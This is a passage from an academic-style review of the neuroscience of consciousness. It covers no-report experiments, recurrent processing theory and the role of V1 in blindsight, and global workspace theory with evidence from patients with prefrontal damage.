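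A definition cannot settle whether access is part of experience either. Mudrik, Faivre and colleagues (2025), in *On a confusion about there being two types of consciousness*, propose that a conscious state must meet two conditions. Its content must have the right form to be experienced, and some other system must access it. Theories about sensory areas and theories about the workspace could then both be right, each about one condition. Phillips, replying in *In defense of a distinction*, calls this "a partisan coup not a negotiated peace". Block claims that experience can occur without access. Calling a state with the right form but no access only "potentially" phenomenal does not refute that claim, and we would still need a term for actual experiences without access, if there are any.

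### Experiments without report

A no-report paradigm is an experiment that infers what subjects experience without asking them at the time. Researchers find another sign that matches subjects' reports, then rely on that sign when subjects stop reporting. If some brain activity disappears along with the reports, it was probably part of reporting.

In 2014, Frässle and colleagues studied binocular rivalry without relying on reports. They showed each eye a grating moving in a different direction. People's eyes follow the movement they see, drifting slowly one way and jerking back. Pupil size also helped, because the pupil shrinks when the brighter of two pictures is dominant. Both signs agreed with people's reports, so the experimenters could scan people who simply watched and still tell when the percept changed. When people gave reports, activity in the frontal, parietal and occipital lobes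 accompanied changes in the percept. Block (2019) recounts in *What Is Wrong with the No-Report Paradigm and How to Fix It* that without reports, the activity was mainly in areas at the back and middle of the brain, and the frontal contribution was minor.

In an experiment published in 2012, Michael Pitts and colleagues gave people a demanding task while line segments in the same display sometimes formed a square. After 240 squares, the experimenters asked what people had noticed, and more than half had missed the squares. Everyone then repeated the task, and this time they all afterwards reported seeing squares. In a final phase, the squares became part of the task.

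Electrical recordings from the scalp showed three kinds of activity. Between 220 and 260 milliseconds, the response to squares differed from the response to random lines whether or not people noticed the squares. Between 300 and 340 milliseconds, it differed only if they noticed them. Further differences appeared only when the squares mattered to the task. The second response is the best candidate for a correlate of seeing the squares. But the experimenters asked about the squares only at the end of each phase, so some people who denied seeing them might have seen them briefly and forgotten.

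The brain activity that appears last in such experiments includes the P3b, part of the P300 wave, which some theorists have regarded as a signature of consciousness. In 2020 Cohen, Ortego, Kyroudis and Pitts flashed pictures of animals and objects between masking images, which made some pictures visible and others invisible. People reported what they saw on only half the trials. Visible pictures produced a strong P3b when people had to report them and none when they did not. This agrees with the earlier finding that the P300 depends on storing a target in memory. The 2020 result is good evidence that seeing a picture does not require a P3b, provided that people still saw the pictures when they made no report.

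In a 2025 review, Mudrik and colleagues conclude that removing report usually reduces prefrontal activity greatly and leaves sensory activity largely unchanged. But most no-report studies still find some activity that correlates with seeing in parts of the prefrontal cortex, such as the inferior frontal cortex. More recent results from Pitts's laboratory also suggest a more complex picture than a single signal for seeing. *Curriculum Vitae* (Pitts, 2026) lists a 2025 conference presentation on two electrical correlates of consciousness in people making no report, and a 2026 presentation on two stages of visual awareness in people playing a video game.

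Another recent finding makes prefrontal activity harder to use as evidence for either side. *Cortical activity toggles between seen, unseen images* (Mesa, 2026) describes a preprint by Hesse and others on binocular rivalry in macaques and people. While the percept stayed the same, a population of neurons in the inferotemporal and prefrontal cortex switched between representing the seen picture and the suppressed one about every 60 milliseconds. If this holds up, finding a picture represented in the prefrontal cortex does not show that the subject is seeing it.

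### Thinking without reporting

Removing the report does not remove access. A person who watches rivalry without pressing a button could still say which picture is visible, remember it or act on it. Someone who thinks access is part of experience can therefore accept that the P3b reflects reporting, while holding that access remains without a report and depends on other brain activity.

People may also use that access without being asked. Block calls this the "bored monkey" problem. Monkeys in some of these studies spend hours looking at gratings that move up or down, with nothing to do but keep their eyes still. They may start thinking about the direction of motion, and these thoughts would change with the percept. So although experimenters have decoded percepts from the prefrontal cortex of monkeys that made no report, Block does not accept that this activity must be part of seeing.

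He recommends experiments in which the percept changes but people's thoughts about it do not. Brascamp and colleagues came close to this in 2015. They showed each eye a different pattern of moving dots, and every 300 milliseconds all the dots changed direction. When the two patterns had different colours, people noticed when rivalry switched from one eye's pattern to the other's. When both patterns were the same colour, people could not tell these switches from the regular changes of direction. Separate tests, including judgements of how dense the dots were, suggested that people were still seeing one eye's pattern at a time.

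The scanner detected prefrontal activity linked to the switches when the colours differed, but none when they were the same. Block takes this as some evidence that the prefrontal activity comes from noticing a switch. He concedes that the scanner may have missed a small or rapid difference that electrodes on the surface of the brain might detect. At most, the experiment shows that seeing can change without a matching change in what people think. It does not show experience without access, since people could have reported the dots at any time.

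Subjects with no task may instead stop paying attention. Duman, Ehmann and colleagues (2022), in *The No-Report Paradigm*, argue that people with little to do alternate between watching the display and daydreaming, so researchers may be measuring disengagement. Prefrontal activity that disappears without report may then do so because the subjects' experience of the display has faded too. The bored monkey objection concerns the opposite result, where prefrontal activity that remains without report may come from subjects' thoughts about what they see.

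Conditions with and without report can also differ in other ways. Wilke and colleagues trained monkeys to report when a red disc vanished from view as moving dots appeared. In the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus, neurons changed their firing when the disc vanished, whether or not the monkeys had to report it. Slower rhythms in the same area weakened only when the monkeys had to report it. This seems to link the rhythms to reporting, but the ambiguity of the displays might explain the difference instead. Duman and colleagues note that the trials with report used ambiguous displays, in which the disc vanished about half the time, whereas the trials without report used displays with a predictable outcome.

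### Whether experience is continuous

Researchers usually interpret no-report trials by assuming that an awake person with a picture in plain view goes on experiencing it whether or not anyone asks. In *Revisiting the neural correlates of consciousness* (The Transmitter, September 2026), the philosopher Francis Fallon and Michael Pitts question the broader assumption behind this, that waking life is a continuous stream of conscious representations. They argue that this assumption has led the field to an impasse, and that experience may instead have an uneven rhythm, which they compare to ragtime.

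The idea has precedents. *Is Consciousness a "Stream"?* contrasts the Buddhist Abhidharma view of the mental stream with that of William James, who held that we experience our changing mental states as continuous even across gaps. On James's account, a gap that we don't notice doesn't feel like a gap, so the apparent continuity of waking life is poor evidence that it is continuous.

If experience comes and goes in this way, trials without a task are much harder to interpret. In the study by Cohen's group, people without a task might have experienced the visible pictures on only some trials, or not at all. The missing P3b would then no longer show that people can see a picture without a P3b. Eye movements would not rule this out. When people report what they see, their eye movements match the reports, but Block notes that rivalry can also occur between patterns that people do not see, so eye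 movements that indicate rivalry do not necessarily indicate experience.

Sensory activity that continued on such trials would also be weaker evidence that this activity is enough for experience, because being awake and looking at the screen would no longer show that the person experienced the picture. Experimenters could interrupt at random and ask people what they were seeing, but the question might bring the picture into experience, just as opening the refrigerator turns on the light.

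## Recurrent processing theory and the primary visual cortex

Anyone who thinks that people experience more than they have access to must say what kind of sensory activity is enough for experience. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme's answer is recurrent processing theory, which he developed largely from recordings in monkeys' visual cortex. Visual signals travel forwards from the eye through a series of areas, and later areas also send signals back to earlier ones. Lamme holds that the forward signals alone are always unconscious, and that experience begins when signals travel in both directions between visual areas.

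*Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025) collects statements from advocates of five theories. In his statement, Lamme divides the brain's response to a picture into four stages.

1. For about the first 100 milliseconds, a feedforward sweep runs from V1 through the later visual areas, whose cells pick out features such as colour, orientation and motion.
2. The sweep may go on to frontal motor areas, at about 200 milliseconds, and prepare an action there.
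3. Around the same time, later visual areas send signals back to earlier ones. This local recurrence groups the features into objects.
4. The exchange spreads to frontal areas, and the person can now attend to the picture, remember it and report it.

These timings are approximate. In Lamme's 2001 version of the theory, as summarised in *Why is “blindsight” blind?* (Silvanto, 2015), signals reach V1 at 40 milliseconds and the parietal and temporal cortex at 60, and recurrence begins at around 100.

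In recurrent processing theory, how far signals travel is separate from whether they return. A sweep that reaches the frontal cortex without feedback can influence behavior but remains unconscious. Recurrence in the visual cortex is experience, but the person has access to that experience only when the recurrence includes the frontal cortex.

Lamme writes that local recurrence "might already be sufficient" for a conscious percept. The stronger, constitutive claim is that seeing a face consists in this exchange of signals for as long as the seeing lasts, and that frontal activity only makes the experience available for report. Lamme supports this claim by arguing that recurrence explains what seeing is like. Thirty or forty visual areas process different kinds of information, yet people see a face as one thing with a shape, a colour and a position, because recurrence brings these features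 together.

The explanation is incomplete because the visual system can combine some features without feedback. Lamme (2020), in *Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing*, notes that many cells respond to a particular combination of orientation and direction of motion through forward connections alone. Silvanto and Campana, in *Awareness in primary visual cortex*, object that the theory describes the experimental evidence without explaining why feedback should produce awareness when forward signals do not.

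### Masking and figures on a background

Much of the evidence comes from pictures in which a square of short parallel lines lies on a background of lines with a different slant. Each cell in V1 responds to a small patch of the picture, and its first response is the same whether the line in that patch belongs to the square or to the background. Silvanto and Campana give the time course in monkeys. At 50 milliseconds the cells respond to the slant of the lines. By 80 milliseconds they respond more strongly to the edge of the square than to the rest of the picture, and by 100 milliseconds they also respond more strongly to its interior than to the background. These differences depend on lines well outside each cell's patch, so V1 presumably gets that information from later visual areas, whose cells each cover more of the picture.

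Lamme reports that anaesthesia removes this late difference but not the early response. The late difference is also missing when an awake monkey fails to see the square. Backward masking has the same effect. A second picture follows the first after perhaps 40 milliseconds, and people do not see the first. *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"* (2016) sets out Lamme's explanation that the first picture still causes a feedforward sweep, but the sweep from the second suppresses recurrent processing of the first. Similarly, Johannes Fahrenfort and colleagues found in 2012 that the fusiform face area responded to faces people did not see, but interacted with lower visual areas only when people saw the faces.

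These results are good evidence that a feedforward sweep is not enough for seeing, provided that people and monkeys do not see what they fail to report. They are weaker evidence that recurrence is needed, since a mask changes the stimulus and may do more than interrupt feedback. They do not show that recurrence is the experience. The brain might have to separate a square from its background before some further process makes the square conscious, in which case masking would abolish the experience by removing a prerequisite. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement* (2008) finds strong evidence that recurrence may be necessary but finds it unclear whether recurrence is sufficient, because Lamme's theory allows no sign of experience other than recurrence itself.

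It is also uncertain how far the results generalise. Silvanto and Campana point out that separating a figure from its background is demanding, so feedback may matter more for this than for seeing a plain patch of light.

*Recurrence affects the geometry of visual representations across the ventral visual stream* (2025) combined masking with brain scans and electrical recordings to trace the effects of recurrence in people looking at objects. The effects began in the early visual cortex at around 100 milliseconds, and two later phases followed in the lateral occipital cortex at around 175 and 300 milliseconds. There, recurrence shifted the representation from mid-level features towards higher-level ones. All three phases take place within the visual cortex, so proponents of a theory that identifies experience with local recurrence need to specify which phases constitute experience. The results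 also suggest that recurrence contributes to ordinary object vision, as one would expect whether it is a constituent of seeing or a prerequisite for it.

### What V1 contributes

According to the 2001 version of Lamme's theory, later areas had to send signals back to V1 before a person could be conscious of what those areas represented. Researchers can test this in people who have lost V1 on one side of the brain to injury, which leaves them blind in the opposite half of the visual field.

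In 1973 Pöppel and colleagues found that patients with such damage could move their eyes towards lights they said they could not see. Lawrence Weiskrantz and colleagues found that a patient could also point to unseen targets, and they named the ability blindsight. Weiskrantz later gave patients what he called commentary keys. *A little history goes a long way* (2020) recounts that on every trial the patients guessed something about the stimulus, then pressed a key to say whether they had seen it.

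Some pathways from the eye bypass V1, so later visual areas still respond to stimuli in the blind field when V1 is damaged. Magnetic pulses to these areas make patients' guesses about the stimuli worse, which shows that the guesses depend on the remaining activity. *The nature of blindsight* (2022) explains that, on Lamme's account, patients keep the feedforward sweep but lose the feedback to V1 that would have made it conscious. De Graaf and Sack describe a patient who consciously saw motion in only one half of the visual field, although area V5 responded almost equally in both hemispheres.

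But the damage might abolish experience more simply, by depriving the later visual areas of their main source of input, without which they respond poorly. Silvanto reviews recordings from macaques after surgeons had removed V1 on one side. In the affected part of V5, 66% of the cells still responded to moving bars, but only 5% responded strongly. In another experiment, responses came an average of 30 to 320 milliseconds later than normal. The patient's scans do not rule out a similar problem in people, because they measure slow changes in blood flow and would miss much of this weakening and delay.

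However, weak input does not fully explain blindsight. The most studied patient, GY, lost almost all of his left V1 in a car accident at age eight. He was about half as sensitive to a target when he had to say whether it was present as when he had to choose between alternatives. Healthy people looking at very faint targets showed no significant difference between the two tasks, so GY's blindsight is not just ordinary vision near its limit.

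Magnetic stimulation at least partly avoids the problem of weak input because the coil activates V5 directly. When Cowey and Walsh used it on GY's brain in 2000, he saw phosphenes when they stimulated the intact side but not when they stimulated the damaged side. A blind person with an intact V1 did see phosphenes, so blindness alone does not explain why GY saw none on stimulation of the damaged side.

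In *Fast backprojections from the motion to the primary visual area*, Pascual-Leone and Walsh (2001) tested the role of feedback in people with normal vision. They applied one pulse over V5, strong enough to make participants see a moving phosphene, and another over V1, too weak to produce a phosphene by itself. The movement became weaker or disappeared when the V1 pulse came 10 to 40 milliseconds after the V5 pulse, but the V1 pulse had no effect when it came first. The later V1 pulse evidently disrupted something that V1 had already received from V5.

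In 2005, Silvanto and others reversed the pulse strengths. They applied a pulse over V5 that was too weak to cause a phosphene, followed 10 to 50 milliseconds later by a strong one over V1. The resulting phosphene had the movement and shape typical of phosphenes from V5 stimulation. Two weak pulses produced no phosphene. In a separate experiment with real moving stimuli, pulses over V1 interfered with detection at about 40 and 80 milliseconds after the stimulus ended, while pulses over V5 interfered between those times.

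This is the best evidence that normal brains need feedback from V5 to V1, or to its neighbours, since a coil over V1 also affects V2 and V3. De Graaf and Sack conclude that the feedback is either a prerequisite or a substrate of the experience, not a consequence. In 2010 Koivisto and colleagues asked people to rate how well they saw a moving stimulus and to say which way it moved. Late pulses reduced the ratings, but they also made people worse at judging the direction on trials when they reported no awareness. If unconscious discrimination also needs this feedback, the feedback cannot be enough for experience.

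Blindsight patients can tell which way a bar is moving without any feedback to V1 on the damaged side. Silvanto suggests that Koivisto's task was different because the dots moved only tiny distances, and V1 may be needed to register such small movements. So Koivisto's result may hold only for fine detail.

### Seeing without V1

George Riddoch reported in 1917 that some soldiers with gunshot wounds to the visual cortex could see movement, but nothing else, in their blind fields. *Neural patterns of conscious visual awareness in the Riddoch syndrome* (Beyh, Rasche and colleagues, 2023) describes the condition as a crude but conscious experience of some stimuli, especially moving ones. *Unveiling the Riddoch phenomenon* (2025), a study of patients with blindness after a stroke, treats it as a distinct category of residual vision.

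In 2011 ffytche and Zeki reported that patients consciously saw motion in their blind fields, and concluded that neither V1 nor feedback to it is necessary for conscious vision. Signals could plausibly reach V5 without passing through V1. In macaques V5 receives input directly from the thalamus, and in people, according to *A clinico-anatomical dissection of the magnocellular and parvocellular pathways* (2024), signals from very fast movement can reach V5 up to 40 milliseconds before they reach V1. *Area V5* concludes from the patients that V5 can support a crude experience even when it neither receives signals from V1 nor sends any back.

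Mazzi, Savazzi and Silvanto (2017) question this evidence in *On the “blindness” of blindsight*. Nobody knows how much of V1 Riddoch's soldiers had lost, and surviving islands of it could explain what they saw. In the 2011 study, the experimenter sat opposite the patients and watched for eye movements, but may have missed glances that brought the stimulus into the sighted field.

Even when scans confirm that V1 is gone, it can be hard to tell whether a patient sees the movement or only knows that something moved. Some reports describe GY's experience in visual terms, such as "shadows". But he told Weiskrantz that it was "more an awareness but you don't see it", and compared himself to a blind man being told about sight. Researchers call this kind of nonvisual awareness type 2 blindsight.

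One way to check is to ask patients to match what they experience in the blind field with something in the sighted field. But patients in the studies that tried this could not answer that nothing matched, and a match need not be visual. Helen, a monkey without V1, could not tell apart two very different objects that were equally conspicuous, which suggests that she was matching objects by how much they stood out rather than by how they looked.

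Whether patients report awareness also depends on how researchers ask. SL, a 48-year-old woman, lost her left V1 after a stroke, and scans showed no remaining activity there. When she could answer only yes or no to whether she had seen a stimulus, she showed blindsight for orientation, colour, contrast and motion. On a four-point scale from no experience through "brief glimpse" to clear experience, she reported at least some awareness whenever she detected the stimulus. Mazzi and colleagues consider her perhaps the most convincing case of visual experience after complete loss of V1 on one side. Her blindsight may have been degraded sight, though she might also have called a non-visual feeling a glimpse because the scale's second step was low.

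Phosphenes are harder to explain as mere knowledge, because the patient has no object in view to know about. In 2007 Silvanto and colleagues stimulated V5 on both sides of GY's brain, and this time he saw phosphenes in his blind field as well as his sighted one. After he looked at a coloured display with his sighted field, the phosphenes in both fields were coloured. The intact hemisphere probably made this possible, since colours shown only to the blind field had no such effect. Some patients also see a complete figure or after-image when a symmetrical shape extends from the sighted field into the blind one, and the intact hemisphere seems to be involved there too.

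In 2014 Mazzi and colleagues produced phosphenes without relying on the intact hemisphere, by stimulating the parietal cortex of the damaged hemisphere in two patients who had lost V1 completely on that side. Both saw phosphenes in the blind field, and stronger pulses made them more likely, much as in healthy people. In later recordings from SL and another patient, brain activity began to differ about 70 to 100 milliseconds after the pulse, depending on whether the patient saw a phosphene. The second patient showed this timing after both parietal and occipital pulses. Mazzi and colleagues argue that if parietal activity had to return to V1 before a phosphene could appear, the difference should have come later after parietal pulses than after occipital ones.

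These cases are less decisive because the brain can compensate for damage. GY had decades to recover, and his brain has an unusually strong pathway from the thalamus on the intact side to V5 on the damaged side. The two patients in the 2014 study lost V1 as adults and took part 6 and 30 months later, and Silvanto thinks it unlikely that new connections explain their phosphenes. But some changes in the brain's organisation take only days or weeks, so six months is long enough for other areas to take over some of V1's role. These patients show most directly that a brain that has lost V1 on one side can still produce visual experience in the blind field, but V1 may still contribute to the experience in a normal brain.

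### Constituent, prerequisite or switch

Lamme holds that activity in V1 is part of an experience when V1 exchanges signals with later areas. His view assumes that the experience consists in this recurrent processing, which disappears when experience does, even though the feedforward sweep continues. Masking and stimulation support only the claim that recurrent processing and experience disappear together, so the assumption rests mainly on how well recurrence explains the unity of what people see.

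The patients with phosphenes are a bigger problem for the special role of V1 than for recurrence. Other visual areas can still exchange signals when V1 is missing, and 70 milliseconds is enough time for that, since V5 affects V1 within 10 to 40 milliseconds. Silvanto and Campana left open whether visual experience needs feedback to V1 in particular or whether an exchange between any two visual areas is enough. The second possibility fits the patients better but is much harder to test, because no ordinary lesion removes every such exchange while leaving the forward signals intact.

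Francis Crick and Christof Koch argued that V1 is unlikely to be among the true correlates of experience, and de Graaf and Sack accordingly suggest that its activity may be a prerequisite for experience rather than part of it. This view is right only if activity elsewhere would be enough for the experience if it could arise without V1. Mazzi's study of two patients comes closest to testing that condition. The rivalry recordings, in which few V1 cells followed the percept, also support the view that V1 is a prerequisite, but only if the constituents of an experience must change with its content.

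Silvanto proposes that exchanges between V1 and later areas may give activity the timing that distant areas need to synchronise, and that consciousness may depend on this synchrony. On this account, without V1, the late and irregular responses in areas such as V5 can still guide a guess but cannot synchronise with activity elsewhere. Mazzi and colleagues add that a magnetic pulse might create the synchrony artificially by making many neurons fire at once, which would explain why stimulation produces clear experiences in patients who see little or nothing of ordinary objects. No one has yet shown that a pulse creates this synchrony in these patients.

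V1 might instead be a difference-maker like a radio's on-off switch, which determines whether there is sound but not how loud it is. The comparison holds only if changes to V1 mainly affect whether people see, rather than what they see. The paired-pulse results of 2005 fit it well, since the strength of the V1 pulse determined whether there was a phosphene and the V5 pulse made it appear to move. But damage to a small part of V1 blinds a person only in the corresponding part of the visual field, so V1 would have to be more like a panel of switches, one for each place. The comparison also leaves open whether V1 is a constituent or a prerequisite, because a switch can be part of the mechanism it controls, as a radio's is, or a cause outside it, as a mains switch is.

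### Recurrence without awareness

Recurrence also occurs in unconscious animals. When Jean Bullier's laboratory inactivated V5 in anaesthetised animals, cells in V1 responded less to faint moving bars, so V5 must have been sending useful feedback to V1 under anaesthesia. The effect was smaller for more conspicuous bars, even though conspicuous things are easy to see and losing V1 ends almost all sight of them too. Silvanto and Campana infer that this feedback reflects a general principle of cortical processing and has no special link to awareness.

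Lamme accepts that some interactions between features survive anaesthesia, including those that make a patch look brighter or darker because of its surroundings. Some also seem to survive masking, though not when invisibility is tested most strictly. He replies that experience accompanies perceptual organisation, the grouping of distant features into objects with a layout, and that anaesthesia and masking remove the signals for this organisation.

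The reply deals with Bullier's results, but it changes the theory. If recurrence can be unconscious when it only adjusts the response to a faint bar, then it is not sufficient for experience, and its function also matters. In their summary of theories, Mudrik and colleagues classify Lamme's as functionalist, with recurrence as the way most brains happen to carry out the relevant functions. On that reading, experience consists in organising the scene, and feedback is part of experience only because it does the organising.

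Unattended pictures raise a further difficulty because they produce even the signals for perceptual organisation. In the attentional blink, people who are busy with one target miss another that follows soon after. Fahrenfort and colleagues (2017) used this effect with Kanizsa figures, in which notched discs create an illusory shape. They could tell from brain activity whether the discs formed this shape. Masking disrupted this signal, but the attentional blink did not, although people reported missing the figure in both cases.

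If we believe the reports, these people had the right kind of recurrence without the experience. Lamme instead holds that they experienced the figure but had no access to it, which assumes that experience overflows access. He defends treating unattended pictures differently from masked ones by arguing that a person can see an unattended picture by turning attention to it, but can do nothing to reveal a masked one. But that shows only that the unattended picture could become conscious, which his opponents accept. Lamme says that the debate between his theory and those that stress the frontal cortex has become "almost a matter of taste", because each side defines consciousness by a different criterion.

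If reports can miss experiences, it is also less clear that the feedforward sweep is unconscious. *V1 as an egocentric cognitive map* (2021) reverses Lamme's view, arguing that forward processing in one layer of V1 reflects visual experience while feedback from higher areas reflects cognition. It criticises Lamme's side for equating what is visible with what people can detect. If people can see things they cannot detect, they might see masked pictures too. Lamme needs to trust people who report seeing nothing under masking while doubting people who report seeing nothing during the attentional blink.

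In a 2026 rivalry preprint by Hesse and others, inferotemporal neurons alternated between representing the seen picture and the suppressed one. If feedback sustains only the representation of the seen picture, the finding fits Lamme's theory. If feedback sustains both, local recurrence occurs for a picture that people say they do not see. To find out, experimenters would have to interrupt the feedback during each phase, because knowing which picture the cells represent does not show what keeps them active.

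## Global neuronal workspace theory and the prefrontal cortex

Lamme holds that when activity spreads from visual to frontal areas, people gain access to an experience they are already having. According to global neuronal workspace theory, there is no experience until activity spreads widely through the brain. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues proposed the theory in 1998, building partly on a psychological theory that Bernard Baars developed in the 1980s.

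### From unconscious processing to ignition

In the collection of statements by Mudrik and colleagues, Dehaene explains how a content becomes conscious. His account has four main steps.

1. Many specialised networks work in parallel, each on its own kind of information, such as faces or words. All of this processing is unconscious, however elaborate it is.
2. One content gains access to workspace neurons, whose long fibres link distant areas, especially in the prefrontal and parietal cortex. A strong stimulus and attention both improve its chances.
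3. The workspace neurons amplify the signals that reached them. If the activity passes a threshold, it rises abruptly and sustains itself, which Dehaene calls ignition.
4. The content becomes available to many other systems at once, so the person can name it, remember it, reason about it or act on it.

While one content occupies the workspace, others cannot enter it, but they may stay in sensory areas in what Dehaene calls a preconscious form. In some experiments, a cue that comes hundreds of milliseconds after a faint stimulus still makes people see it. Dehaene concludes that the state of the workspace, not the stimulus, determines when an experience starts and how long it lasts. Ignition can also happen without any stimulus, as when someone recalls a memory. He accepts that it would count against the theory if people could experience two incompatible contents at once.

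Dehaene and Jean-Pierre Changeux demonstrated ignition in a computer simulation, described in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness* (2005). Their network had four areas, A to D, with A and B closest to the input. Every stimulus, however short, caused a brief pulse of activity in A and B. If the stimulus lasted longer than a threshold duration, activity also spread to C and D, which sent back signals that strengthened it. This produced a long-lasting state involving all four areas. Only the neurons coding for one object took part, and they inhibited neurons coding for competing objects.

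This feedback explains why a small change in the stimulus can have a large effect. Activity dies away if the stimulus is below a threshold, but the feedback loop sustains it if the stimulus is above. *Brain Dynamics Underlying the Nonlinear Threshold for Access to Consciousness* (Del Cul, Baillet and Dehaene, 2007) found that people's reports also change sharply, with people seeing a masked target only if the mask comes more than about 50 milliseconds later. But Dehaene and Changeux acknowledged that a sharp threshold can arise at any stage of vision, even in the retina, so finding one in people's reports does not show that the workspace produced it.

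Recordings from monkeys fit the model more closely. Van Vugt, Dagnino and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold for conscious report*, trained monkeys to look towards a faint spot if they detected it and towards a different location if they did not. Frontal activity was strong and sustained when a monkey reported the spot. It was weaker and soon decayed when the monkey missed the spot, although V1 and V4 had responded strongly. Frontal activity also rose when the monkey reported a spot that was not there.

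Dehaene argues that V1 and V4 cannot be the basis of conscious perception because they respond strongly whether or not the monkey reports the spot. The results do not establish this, since the strength of firing in visual areas does not show whether those areas were exchanging signals, which is what matters on Lamme's theory. The monkeys also had to report a decision on every trial, so the sustained frontal activity may reflect the decision.

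### Availability and the prefrontal hub

The theory combines a claim about what experience is with a claim about anatomy. *Global workspace model of consciousness and its electromagnetic correlates* quotes an earlier statement by Dehaene's group that global availability "is what we subjectively experience as a conscious state". On this constitutive claim, being conscious of a face is having information about it available throughout the system. The anatomical claim is that the prefrontal cortex, the part of the frontal lobes in front of the motor areas, is an important hub for making information available in this way in human brains.

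Dehaene calls it a "common error" to equate the theory with claims about prefrontal areas. He describes the workspace neurons as redundant and widely distributed. Baars, Geld and Kozma (2021), in *Global Workspace Theory (GWT) and Prefrontal Cortex*, likewise attribute consciousness to widespread activity in the cortex and thalamus. If a patient lost the whole prefrontal cortex but kept having experiences, with contents still available to the rest of the brain through other long-range neurons, that would refute the claim that the prefrontal cortex is necessary but not the constitutive claim. Even if losing the prefrontal cortex always ended experience, the region might be only a prerequisite.

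Michel (2022) points out in *Conscious Perception and the Prefrontal Cortex* that the constitutive claim is ambiguous. The workspace may be like a blackboard onto which the brain copies a content from a sensory area. The experience then consists in the copy, and the original activity in the visual cortex is only one of its causes. Or the workspace may be like a router that connects the original activity to other systems. Michel compares this with joining the army, where the recruit is the same person as before but has a new role. On this reading, activity in the face area becomes part of the experience once the workspace recruits it. George Mashour, Dehaene and others favoured the router in a 2020 review, which described the workspace as distributed over many brain regions.

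Higher-order theories also give the prefrontal cortex a role. They hold that a perception is conscious only if the person is in some way aware of having it. The prefrontal cortex helps people monitor their own mental states, so it is a natural place to look for this awareness. In Hakwan Lau's version, it distinguishes sensory activity that reflects something real from activity that reflects imagination or noise. Evidence that experience depends on the prefrontal cortex would therefore not by itself favour the workspace theory over higher-order theories.

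### What patients can lose

In 2017 two groups published opposing articles in the same journal on whether the prefrontal cortex is necessary for experience. Boly, Massimini and colleagues (2017) argued in *Are the Neural Correlates of Consciousness in the Front* that it is not, relying heavily on patients who had lost much of it in both hemispheres.

One of them, Patient A, had large parts of both frontal lobes removed. According to a 1936 report, A then toured a neurological institute in a party of five that included two distinguished neurologists. Nobody noticed anything unusual for more than an hour, until someone pointed A out. Another patient, KM, lost nearly all of the prefrontal cortex on both sides in an operation for epilepsy, and his IQ improved. A young man fell on an iron spike that passed through both frontal lobes. He later married, raised two children and had a professional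 life, and he never complained of perceptual problems.

Damage further back can leave patients unable to recognise faces, distinguish colours or see more than one object at a time. Boly and colleagues found little evidence that frontal damage removes particular contents of experience in this way. They also note that 98% of patients still in a vegetative state a year after a head injury had damage to the rear part of the corpus callosum, the bundle of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. Frontal damage did not predict which patients would remain in that state. The comparison between frontal and posterior damage is uneven, however, because broad damage to the posterior cortex on both sides is extremely rare, so there is no posterior case to set beside Patient A.

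Brian Odegaard, Robert Knight and Hakwan Lau defended prefrontal theories in the companion article, whose title asks whether "a few null findings" should falsify them. Michel takes up their argument that surviving patients are unlikely to settle the question, because prefrontal circuits are redundant and other tissue can compensate for the damage before anyone tests the patient. He adds that destroying the whole prefrontal cortex on both sides would probably kill most people or leave them unable to take part in a study. The patients in the literature therefore probably have smaller lesions.

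The published cases partly support this. Boly and colleagues' list of the areas removed from KM does not include Brodmann areas 8 and 24, which are both prefrontal on standard maps. Patient A's surgeons spared area 6 and Broca's area. The spike injured the young man's frontal lobes without removing them. These cases show that a person can still have experiences after losing much of the prefrontal cortex, though not that a person can have them with none of it. This counts against any theory that treats one of the parts these patients lost as indispensable.

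Michel also argues that patients' spontaneous reports could never refute the workspace theory. On that theory, the same mechanisms make a content conscious and make it available for report. If a patient says she sees red, information about red must be available to her, so those mechanisms must be working. Such reports could not refute higher-order theories either, because a patient who reports seeing red must be aware of seeing it.

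This argument defends the constitutive claim better than it defends the claim that the prefrontal cortex is necessary. If someone with no prefrontal tissue could report seeing red, that would show both that the content was available and that availability does not require prefrontal tissue. After a partial lesion, the surviving tissue could still have made the content available, but this explanation becomes less plausible the more tissue a patient has lost.

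Patients may also fail to notice what they have lost. Studies have found that between 19% and 88% of people left blind in half of the visual field by a stroke were unaware of it, depending partly on how soon after the stroke they were tested. Michel expects prefrontal damage to make such unawareness more likely, because noticing a deficit probably requires access and self-monitoring. That is a good reason not to rely on casual conversation with a patient like A. Still, a simple test reveals blindness in half of the visual field, whereas the controlled tests Michel cites found subtler changes after prefrontal damage, such as missed targets, neglect of one side of space and higher thresholds for seeing.

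### Higher thresholds and frontal stimulation

Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) ran the best known of these tests, reported in *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*. They measured how long the interval between a 16-millisecond target and its mask had to be for patients with prefrontal damage to see the target. The patients needed a longer interval than healthy people, even when the experimenters controlled for attention, and the effect was greatest after damage to the left anterior prefrontal cortex. The damage affected what patients said they saw more than how well they identified the targets. When patients reported seeing a target, they identified it about as well as healthy people did.

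The workspace theory explains this pattern well. If damage weakens the amplifying loop, a stimulus has to last longer to trigger ignition, but once ignition occurs the content should be available as usual. Boly and colleagues reply that the threshold rose only slightly and that the patients still saw the targets, so the damaged areas may be a background condition that modulates the true correlate. Both interpretations fit the results. Damage to an area that merely made the visual cortex more responsive would also raise the threshold, and would leave perception normal when the stimulus exceeded it.

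Magnetic stimulation has given mixed results. In one experiment, a pulse over the frontal eye field, an area that helps control gaze and attention, made people better at detecting a faint target. The pulse came 40 milliseconds before the target, so its immediate effect counts as a prerequisite of the experience. In 2010 Rounis and others reported that repeated pulses over the prefrontal cortex made people less likely to call a target visible, without affecting how well they identified it. *Response to Ruby et al* (Bor, Barrett and colleagues, 2018) describes a later attempt to repeat and extend that study, which found no good evidence that such pulses impair people's ability to judge their own perception. Some of the original researchers dispute this failed replication.

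Studies of pictures that people can see in two ways give clearer evidence that frontal activity has a causal role. An earlier experiment found that pulses over the frontal cortex did not affect spontaneous switches between the two views. In 2021, however, Weilhammer and colleagues found that pulses over the inferior frontal cortex made switches less frequent. Their model of the brain scans suggested that signals of conflict build up in this area until it sends feedback to the visual cortex, which then settles on one view. Michel concludes that frontal activity is not just a consequence of the switch, but he leaves open whether it is part of the new percept or only helps to select it. The build-up starts before the new percept appears, so it cannot be part of that percept.

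### Electrical stimulation

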